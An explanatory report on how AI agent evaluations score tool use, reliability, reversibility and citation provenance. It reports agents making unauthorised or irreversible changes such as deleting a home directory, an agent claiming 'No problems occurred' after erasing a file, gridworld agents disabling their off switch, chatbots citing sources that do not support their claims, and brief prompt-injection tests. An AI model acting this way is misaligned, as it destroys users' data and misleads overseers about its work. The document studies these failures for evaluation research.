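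A merge shows that a change passed the company's review process. If that process becomes more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, when somebody has found a problem serious enough to undo the change. A steady revert rate is therefore evidence against a sudden, large increase in plainly broken code. But it doesn't include bugs that nobody has noticed or that a later patch fixed, and it is little help in judging whether the code will be hard to maintain. The rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, and that their share of pull requests fell only because pull requests overall rose 1.8 times.

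He and colleagues checked whether later patches were repairing AI-written code by looking for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written pull request merged. The pull request's author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

Review is thin outside this company too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests to open-source projects by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, while the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the data was weighted by contributor,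 so a minority of prolific contributors may explain it.

### What counts as using a tool well

A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as a web search, a Python interpreter or a command that changes a booking. Some benchmarks score the call itself, some score its effect on a database, and others score only the agent's final answer.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, first scored models on their function calls, and later versions added longer tasks. In its simplest tests, the model gets a request and a list of functions, and the scorer compares the model's chosen function and arguments with an accepted answer. For example, if a user asks for the weather in Oslo, the model passes if it calls the weather function with "Oslo" as the argument.

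Some questions offer only functions that are irrelevant to the request, and the right response is to call none of them, so one kind of needless call lowers the score. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models got an average of 80.2% of these questions right and open-source models 62.5%. But a test that ends with the call can't show whether the agent would have asked for permission first or what it would have done with the result.

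For customer service, the effect matters more than the exact sequence of calls. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built simulated shops and airlines in which an agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and follows a written company policy. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. The policy doesn't allow both, so the customer prefers whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The score is:

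r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, here meaning that the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The run fails if either factor is 0.

This end-state check protects well against unwanted changes, even ones the benchmark's designers didn't predict, because the scorer compares the whole database. An agent that handles a return perfectly will still fail if it also cancels another order or changes an address.

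Reading data doesn't change the database, so the agent can look through every order the customer has ever placed without lowering its score. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can score 1 without it. The customer did want the return, so the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked.

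Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), allows more kinds of check. A task's designer can combine database and information checks with tests for particular conditions, a list of calls the agent must make, and descriptions of what should have happened in the conversation. Such a description could cover the missing confirmation. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), scoring for the shop and airline tasks still depends on the database and the information given to the customer.

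The telecom tasks in τ²-bench test only for particular conditions, such as whether the customer's phone has service. These tests can miss unwanted changes that a comparison of the whole database would catch. If an agent restored the customer's service but also switched on roaming for somebody else's line, a test for service alone would still pass.

OpenAI's BrowseComp consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to verify. An agent can search as it likes, and only its final answer is scored, regardless of how many pages it read or how good its sources were. This is reasonable for a test of finding facts, since an extra search usually does little harm beyond the time and money it takes. But free use of tools makes the scorer harder to protect. NIST, the American standards institute, warns that loopholes are a particular problem when agents can run code or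 use the internet.

In their simplest forms, the rules treat the same behaviour very differently:

| Behaviour | Matching the expected call | Comparing the final database | Checking the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a needless lookup | fails | no effect | no effect |
| Reads a full customer file when one field would do | fails if it takes a different call | no effect | no effect |
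| Makes a correct change without asking first | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Makes an unwanted change to the database | fails | fails | no effect unless the answer changes |

### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles returns for thousands of customers has to work reliably, and a single successful run is weak evidence that it does. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. The older metric pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. For an agent with an 80% chance of success per attempt and k = 4:

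pass^4 = 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

pass@4 = 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. But when an agent cancels a customer's booking by mistake, the customer doesn't benefit from the three other attempts that would have gone well.

The estimate of pass^k for a task is the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible sets of four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is about 21%. The estimate of pass@4 is 100%, because any four of these runs include at least one success.

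The benchmark averages pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all k attempts, over its tasks. Unlike the average success rate, this average depends on how success is spread across tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of solving each task has a pass^4 of 41%, while one that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^4 of 80%. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

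Some inconsistency comes from the test itself. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the original shop tasks, including 12% critical errors, and 16% in their telecom tasks, including 6% critical errors. These errors can lower pass^k even when the agent does nothing wrong. Pass^k also leaves out anything the scorer doesn't check, so an agent that changes orders without confirmation in all four attempts can still have a perfect pass^4.

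### When extra calls are free

A reward for the final answer gives an agent no reason to economise on tools. Zeng and colleagues express the trade-off as a condition for when a call is worth making:

ΔP > (λ/R) × ΔC

Here ΔP is how much the call raises the chance of a right answer, R is the reward for being right, ΔC is the extra cost, and λ is the weight on cost in the score. If λ is zero, any improvement, however small, justifies a call.

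Zeng and colleagues observed the effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter and rewarded only for right answers. During training, its average number of tool-call turns per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8. Some of those calls were useful, since the trained model solved 40% of problems from the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 10% for the original. But the number of calls exceeded the researchers' estimate of how many a successful solution could reasonably need.

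Finished models also make poor decisions about when to use tools. Zeng and colleagues sorted school-level maths problems into easy and hard ones according to how often each model solved them without tools. Six leading models used tools almost as much on easy problems, with an average of 0.53 calls, as on hard ones, with 0.58. Access to tools raised their accuracy on hard problems from 16% to 46% but lowered it on easy ones from 93% to 86%. The size of these changes is uncertain, because chance results would exaggerate both if the same scores were used to sort the problems and to measure accuracy without tools.

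An agent can also learn to call a tool for an irrelevant reason. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained an agent on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. They put a meaningless label that resembled a web index entry in front of every factual question. After training, they put the same label in front of school-level maths problems that the agent hadn't seen. The agent's rate of web searches rose from 0.9% without the label to 40.1% with it.

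Accuracy was 84.4% without the label and 83.0% with it, so checking only the final answer would barely have revealed the habit. A different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, lowered accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6%. The agent formed such habits only for web search, which it had learned to use well. It made little progress on the maths problems in training, and labels that suggested Python code had little effect.

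### Charging for calls

The obvious remedy is to penalize each tool call. Zeng and colleagues continued training their models with a penalty of 0.05 per call, applied only when the final answer was right. A right answer earned 1 before the penalty, and a wrong one earned −1. Even at the limit of 16 calls, a right answer still earned 1 − 16 × 0.05 = 0.2, far more than a wrong one. Under this rule, a single call is worth making if it raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to at least about 82.1%.

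Compared with training on the answer alone, the penalty reduced tool use across three maths benchmarks from 5.1 to 1.7 turns per problem for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 2.8 to 1.1 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points and the larger one's rose slightly, so most of the extra calls had evidently contributed little. The smaller model's biggest loss was on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. That test has only 30 problems, so the difference is little more than one problem.

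Yang and colleagues penalized only the tool calls that a second language model judged unnecessary. The penalty was 0.5 per call and the reward for a right answer was 1, so two unnecessary calls cancelled out a right answer. On the labelled maths problems, needless searches fell to 0.3% or less, and accuracy was higher than without the penalty. However, these problems never need a web search, so the results don't show whether the penalty also made the agent less likely to search when it should.

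That risk exists when people use prompts instead of training to discourage tool use. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that such prompts reduced calls on easy and hard tasks alike, and that accuracy fell most on hard tasks. Asking models to reason before acting was sometimes worse. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described its next call but then didn't produce a valid one. A low number of calls is therefore a good sign only if the model remains accurate on tasks that need the tool.

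A penalty for unnecessary tool calls can discourage useful work even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues define a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer correctly without it. By this definition, an agent merging duplicate customer records doesn't need to export a backup of the table first, because the final list can be correct without one. A judge that applied the definition strictly would deduct 0.5 for the backup, the same as for a pointless web search.

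## Reversibility: whether an action can be undone

Reversibility is whether the people affected by an action can undo its effects, and how much time, money or effort that takes. For example, a company that merges customer records wants a backup so that it can undo a bad merge.

### Why a passing run doesn't show it

A recoverable run and an unrecoverable one can end in the same state. Suppose one agent updates a database inside a transaction, which lets it cancel the changes until it commits them, and checks the result before committing. Another agent runs the same update directly. If the update was right, the two databases are identical, and a check of the end state gives the same result for both runs.

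The log in the customer records example matters only when a merge is wrong, and a run with a wrong merge fails the benchmark with or without a log. Suppose that outside the benchmark, 2% of merging jobs contain an error that surfaces later, and a repair costs $5 with the log and $500 without it. The log then saves an average of 0.02 × $495 = $9.90 per job, but agents with and without a log would both pass 98% of runs on the benchmark.

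An evaluator could study the failed runs separately, but a good agent has few of them, only ten if it passes 98% of 500 tasks. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to measure which later options an action rules out when the agent takes it, whether or not anything goes wrong afterwards.

### Penalising lost options

The early measures come from reinforcement learning, where researchers test them in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

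total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the board, s′ is a baseline state, d measures the deviation between them, and β is the weight of the penalty.

A simple choice for d is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible action, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state:

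d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to x, ranging from 0 if it can never get there to 1 if it is already there. The "max" means that only losses in reachability count.

On one of the test boards, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right. The agent can push it back from there, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route allows an exact return to the start, so the simple measure gives both the maximum penalty.

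Relative reachability penalizes pushing the box into the corner more than pushing it right. Suppose ten states are reachable at the baseline, and pushing the box right makes one of them unreachable while pushing it into the corner makes six unreachable. The deviations are then 0.1 and 0.6, so the penalties differ by 0.5β. If the detour takes two extra moves, each losing 1 point, and the penalty applies once, the agent prefers the detour when 0.5β is more than 2, which means β is above 4. In the experiments, agents with no penalty or with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner, while agents with relative reachability came close to the best possible performance.

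Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

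Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect from auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary goals have values of 10, 8 and 2, which add up to 20, if the agent does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner changes these values to 9, 2 and 2, a total change of 7, and pushing it aside changes them to 9, 8 and 3, a total change of 2. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, the penalty is 0.67 × 7/20 = 0.23 for pushing the crate into the corner and 0.67 × 2/20 = 0.07 for pushing it aside, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

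The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in the crate world five were enough to prevent the side effect. They explain that this works because goals overlap. A crate stuck in a corner, for example, gets in the way of many plans. The designer still has to choose the penalty weight λ carefully. Finishing the task ends the episode and makes every auxiliary goal worth zero, so the agent earns 1 − λ for finishing and never finishes if λ is above 1.

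Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal, so a penalty for losses alone may not discourage it. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests with one common baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for change in either direction did not. But the stricter penalty also discourages useful changes.

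### Choosing a baseline

Both methods depend on the choice of baseline, and each obvious choice creates an incentive nobody wanted.

| Baseline | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state at the start | The agent prevents changes that other people make | It takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own good work | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back |
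| The state if the agent had skipped its last action | The penalty misses delayed effects, and any harm that inaction would cause counts as normal | It spills coffee in a car that would have crashed anyway if the driver had done nothing |

The last baseline worked best overall, provided that the penalty also accounted for what would happen if the agent then stopped acting. Without that addition, the agent incurs no penalty for putting a vase on the belt, because the vase is still whole when the agent lets go of it. An agent using the simplest version of attainable utility preservation disabled the off switch for a similar reason, as the penalty compared only a single step and the shutdown came later.

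These experiments show that the penalties can work in principle, but the boards are tiny. Krakovna and colleagues compared every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to compute what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They also chose β by testing which value scored best on a hidden measure that already counted side effects. A designer who had such a measure for a real office could train the agent on it directly. Researchers have since tried to loosen these requirements. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ as the agent works.

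### Sorting tools into classes

An agent that handles email and databases can reach far too many states for anyone to list. It acts through a limited set of tools, though, and people can classify those in advance. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes, each with a suggested policy:

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
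| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No | Never act alone |

An action is R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Delivering a message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it later, because the outsiders may already have read it.

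A call's class can depend on its arguments and on the deployment. Deleting duplicate customer records would probably be R4 if no copy exists, but could be R1 if a copy was made and confirmed beforehand. Any call the classifier doesn't recognise counts as R4.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. More than half of the tools that change anything are therefore irreversible when judged by their broadest effect. The classifications are drafts made with AI assistance, and they don't show how often agents call each tool.

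MCP already lets developers label their tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these hints are advisory under the specification, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes. Waghmare and Sufi found comparable hints for 481 of their tools and translated them into the five classes. The resulting class differed from the one in their own registry for 118 tools, or about a quarter. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Ten tools that the registry lists as irreversible had a read-only hint. Some disagreement was unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

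It isn't clear which side was right in these cases, because the registry has had little independent checking. Sufi sampled 150 tools and rated 148 of them, matching the registry's rating for 75, going higher for 67 and lower for six. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches, and at least one suggestion was wrong because it didn't account for an option to write output to a file. Waghmare and Sufi say that the match rate of about 51% is neither an estimate of accuracy nor proof that the classes don't work. Much of the disagreement came from unsettled questions, such as whether a change that notifies somebody as a side effect counts as disclosure. The classes will be hard to use as a scoring rule until independent reviewers can apply them consistently.

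### Turning classes into a number

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four similar classes to calculate a reversibility ratio for a task:

ρ = number of available tools that change nothing or have an exact undo / number of available tools

If R0 and R1 count as these two kinds, the 536 tools in the registry have a ratio of 364/536, or about 0.68.

When users change their minds halfway through a job, an action can be worth undoing even though the agent made no mistake. Zhai and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-V3 plan events, arrange travel or publish reports, then giving it a new instruction that contradicted something it had already done. When the agent returned to the earliest conflict, repaired it and continued from there, the quality of its work averaged 3.07 out of 5 and it discarded 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting again from scratch gave about the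 same quality, 3.17, but discarded 11.41 steps. Ignoring the new instruction gave a quality score of 1.99. The tools were simulated and a language model judged the quality.

The ratio is a crude measure because it counts tools rather than calls to them. An agent with 99 harmless tools and one that sends payments has a ratio of 0.99 even if every job ends in a payment. Zhai and colleagues claim that in a run of n steps, at least (1 − ρ)n are expected to be actions that nobody can undo without effort or loss, but this holds only if the agent uses the tools that take such actions at least as often as their share of the list implies. The ratio also treats a tool that sends an apology email the same as one that deletes a database.

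*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer score. Its system searches for a way to undo each proposed change before the agent makes it. Experts write down in advance which tools reverse which others, how confident they are in each entry, and how much an imperfect reversal loses. An exact undo scores w, the experts' confidence in that entry. A partial one, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, scores w × (1 − loss), so a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give 0.81. An irreversible step scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.80.

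Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, shop and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The average reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks, but results often got worse on shop tasks, where OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. With that model, POLAR most often blocked the tool for returning delivered items (150 times). Customers often have good reason to return things, so a low reversibility score is a poor reason to block a return.

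It is also doubtful that the airline gains came from reasoning about reversibility. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues disabled all the undo relations that applied to the airline, which made the system refuse nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing a change leaves the database as it was, which improves the result whenever the change would have been wrong. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that task reward can't show whether POLAR prevented permanent harm.

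### When undoing destroys something else

All these classifications assume that an undo works. Waghmare and Sufi tested several, using made-up files and databases on a local machine.

In one test, an agent edited a file, someone else then edited a different paragraph, and the researchers tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits removed the agent's change and kept the later one. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged, which preserved the later work but didn't undo the agent's edit.

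A database test gave a similar result. An agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and deleting the table also removed that row. The database was then back in its starting state, so a check against that state would have rated the recovery as perfect. The sushi example has the same flaw, because it also treats the starting state as correct even though other people have acted since. A useful test of recovery therefore has to include changes by somebody else and check that they survive.

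Other results depended on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back an unsaved draft in a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. In a richer text editor, the draft was lost in all three. Undoing a commit in Git, the version-control system, restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge, so Waghmare and Sufi's draft label of R1 for that tool needs an exception.

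The cases were chosen to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. The tests also left out crashes and simultaneous edits. The results still show that the availability of an undo command is weak evidence that an action can be undone.

### Benchmarks that score unwanted changes

Some benchmarks partly score reversibility. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists taking irreversible actions without confirmation as a type of failure. It also cites ToolEmu, a 2024 test with emulated tools in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) evaluates the effects of function calls without using a judge.

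*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports detailed results for newer models on SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the goal and, separately, the changes that the user has authorised. A program extracts all successful changes from the record of the run, replays them to check whether the agent reached the goal, and flags any that were not authorised. An agent asked to cancel one meeting in a weekly series can meet the goal but fail the authorisation check if it cancels that meeting and then the whole series.

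Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question first. These tasks set no goal that a run could fail, so every run counts as a success, and any change counts as unauthorised. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorised change, which is the better estimate of what a check of the goal alone would miss in an ordinary task.

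A company that compared models only by success rate could miss large differences in how often they make unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%, while DeepSeek V3.2 met it in 87.6% and made them in 23.9%.

SABENCH measures authorisation, which overlaps only partly with reversibility. An agent can delete an unauthorised comment on an internal ticket, but it can't unsend an authorised email. In 7.6% of runs, the agent made an unauthorised change that people outside the organisation could see, which is the benchmark's closest figure to irreversible harm. The benchmark doesn't measure how serious the consequences would be.

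### A deleted home directory

User reports show what the unscored failures can look like. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were GitHub issues, and the rest came from sources such as forums, blogs and social media.

In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many command lines, a tilde on its own stands for the user's home directory, the folder that holds their personal files. The agent didn't mark the tilde as part of a file name, so the command deleted the home directory. If a benchmark had asked the agent to delete that file, this run would have scored 0, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing.

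Another agent damaged a settings file while installing a tool and then deleted the file, so the user lost their server configurations and access tokens. Agents often failed to notice such harm. In 68% of the cases where their reaction is known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

Zhong and colleagues found that the data loss was permanent in 40% of the cases where they could determine the outcome. Another 31% were easy to repair, for example by retrieving an earlier version from Git, and 29% took substantial effort. These percentages probably overstate the typical damage, because people are less likely to report a deletion they reversed in a minute. We also can't use the reports to estimate how often agents lose data, since nobody knows how many jobs went well.

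### When permanence is the point

Reversibility isn't always desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under their penalty, an agent can still break the eggs if the reward for the omelette is large enough, whereas an absolute ban on irreversible actions would prevent it.

Erasing personal data is a harder case, because the agent fails if the deletion can be undone. Suppose a customer has a legal right to have their record erased. Run B from the customer records example would leave the record in the table and a second copy in the exported file. A benchmark that always rewarded backups would give a higher score to the agent that violated the customer's right.

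Before deleting a record, a careful agent can check that it is the right one and that the request is genuine. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which describes a system for deleting a language model's memories on request, suggests that users may need to confirm every deletion. It also warns that hidden instructions in material the model reads could trigger a deletion tool. A fair score would therefore depend on the task and allow permanent changes that the user asked for.

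### The cost of asking

Asking people for confirmation before acting protects against irreversible mistakes, but they have to answer the questions. In a SABENCH experiment with three models on 115 tasks, a confirmation policy reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of tasks that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Waghmare and Sufi estimated the burden by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from τ²-bench and AgentDojo, a test in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. They counted the points at which a policy based on their classes would have paused for approval. Once the agent had read data, the policy raised to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list.

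In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The policy would have paused before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler policy that asked before any change would have paused in 18. The difference of 11 runs arose because the first policy treated visiting a web page as a way for data to leak. When the researchers counted those visits as ordinary reading, the difference disappeared.

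The classes didn't reduce the number of questions. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the policy would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler policy. Of the 770 such runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a pause. Nobody answered the questions in this replay, so it can't show how many tasks would still have succeeded or how much harm the pauses would have prevented.

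As a rough calculation, suppose a question takes half a minute and the action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a mistake that the user would catch. Asking then saves time only if the mistake would take more than 500 minutes, or about eight hours, to recover from. Mistakes that can be undone rarely take that long, but a deleted home directory easily could. Questions also become less effective when they are frequent. Zhong and colleagues describe users who approve everything without reading it, or switch to a "YOLO mode" that lets the agent run unchecked.

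### Putting the undo outside the model

A company could also leave the model unchanged and make its mistakes recoverable. Existing sandboxes, which restrict the files a command can touch, do this only partly. Zhong and colleagues found that these sandboxes can block legitimate work, which leads people to turn them off, and that an agent can still delete any file inside the permitted area.

YoloFS is a filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. It also saves snapshots of intermediate states, so the agent can see what a command did and return to an earlier state. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS,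 but needed fewer answers from the user with it.

This is a strong argument for placing the safeguard in the filesystem, at least for files. The safeguard doesn't depend on the model remembering an instruction, and it adds few questions for the user. But it can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so the decision to take those actions still matters. If a user waits a day before accepting the changes, a colleague may also have edited the same file in the meantime.

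The same agent can be safe in one company and dangerous in another. If evaluators test it on a filesystem that delays every deletion, a good recoverability score is weak evidence that a customer could recover deleted files on a laptop with no backup.

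## Provenance: where an answer or a change came from

In the customer records example, run B's log is a form of provenance, the record of where a claim, file or change came from and how it was produced. The word covers three kinds of record:

- the sources behind a claim, such as the web page a chatbot cites for a date
- the lineage of a file or dataset, meaning the earlier versions and inputs that went into it
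- the action log, which lists who or what carried out each step

A system can keep one of these records without the others. An action log may show that an agent opened forty web pages but not which one supplied a particular figure. A report may cite a source for every figure without identifying which draft of the budget it used.

Some research benchmarks now score citations, but there is much less evidence that lineage or action logs affect scores.

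### Three ways to get the same mark

Suppose a benchmark asks when a town closed its swimming pool, and the answer key says 2019. One agent finds the year in the council's minutes. Another remembers it from training and looks nothing up. A third narrows it down to 2018, 2019 or 2020 and guesses correctly. All three answer "2019", and each gets 1 point. BrowseComp, which scores only the final answer, would also give them the same score.

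A guesser would get only about 100 out of 300 such questions right, so an answer key is enough to detect guessing over many questions. But it can't be used to tell whether an agent looked up a right answer or remembered it. This matters to a user who wants to check the answer, because an agent that looked it up can point to the minutes, and otherwise the user has to do the search themselves.

### Citation recall and citation precision

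To score sources, a benchmark has to examine the citations as well as the answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that does this automatically. It has 3,000 questions and large collections of 100-word passages. A system finds relevant passages, writes an answer and cites up to three passages for each statement, which usually means each sentence. The two main citation measures are:

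citation recall = share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support

citation precision = share of citations that help to support their statement

A language model trained to detect whether one text implies another checks whether the cited passages support each statement. A citation gets 0 for precision if its passage doesn't support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it. If a statement isn't fully supported by its citations, they all get 0.

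Here is an invented four-sentence answer about the swimming pool:

| Sentence | Passages cited | What the passages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pool opened in 1968. | A | A gives the year | yes | 1 of 1 |
| It closed in 2019 because repairs would have cost £2 million. | B, C | B gives the year, C gives the reason and the cost | yes, together | 2 of 2 |
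| The council sold the site in 2021. | D, E | D reports the sale, E lists opening hours | yes | 1 of 2 |
| Most residents opposed the sale. | F | F quotes one resident who opposed it | no | 0 of 1 |

Citation recall is 3/4, or 75%, and citation precision is 4/6, or about 67%. Passages B and C both count because the second sentence needs both. Some later papers, including *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), also report the harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1:

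F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is about 71%.

In 2023, ChatGPT scored 73.6% for citation recall and 72.5% for citation precision on ALCE's ambiguous factual questions. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete support about half the time. Those models are now out of date, but later papers still used the measures, including *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024).

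The measures don't assess whether a source is reliable. A passage from a satirical website can fully support a false sentence, so ALCE relies on a separate correctness score to catch the error.

### Checking the links in news answers

Journalists have tested citations in commercial products by reading the sources. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in late May and early June 2025. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing and three other criteria.

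They found a significant sourcing problem in 31% of the answers. Some cited a source that didn't support the claim, some gave no source, and others made wrong or unverifiable claims about their source. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Even if all of these answers were also badly sourced, about 11% of the total had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem, and a test of accuracy alone would have missed at least those.

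Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. In an answer about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited a satirical Radio France programme but linked to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph, which contained none of the information in the answer. A companion toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists other sourcing failures, including invented links and misattributed syndicated stories.

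The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants credit their work. They also asked the assistants to use that work where possible, which may have led to some awkward sourcing that an ordinary question wouldn't produce. But a Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, as Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*.

Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for Quebec's five most important news stories, with the address of at least one article for each. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, he collected 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an article. Only 142 of those articles, or 17% of all the addresses, matched what the chatbot had claimed. Another 239 addresses were incomplete and 140 didn't work. Roy counted links to government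 pages as failures because he had asked for news articles, though such a page can be a good source.

These tests used products that have since changed, so their error rates are a poor guide to current versions. In the BBC's part of the 2025 study, 37% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, down from 51% in an earlier round.

### A source that supports a claim may not be where it came from

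A model can cite a passage that fully supports its answer without having used that passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany. The model writes "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cites a retrieved document that agrees. In the paper's terms, the citation is correct because the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

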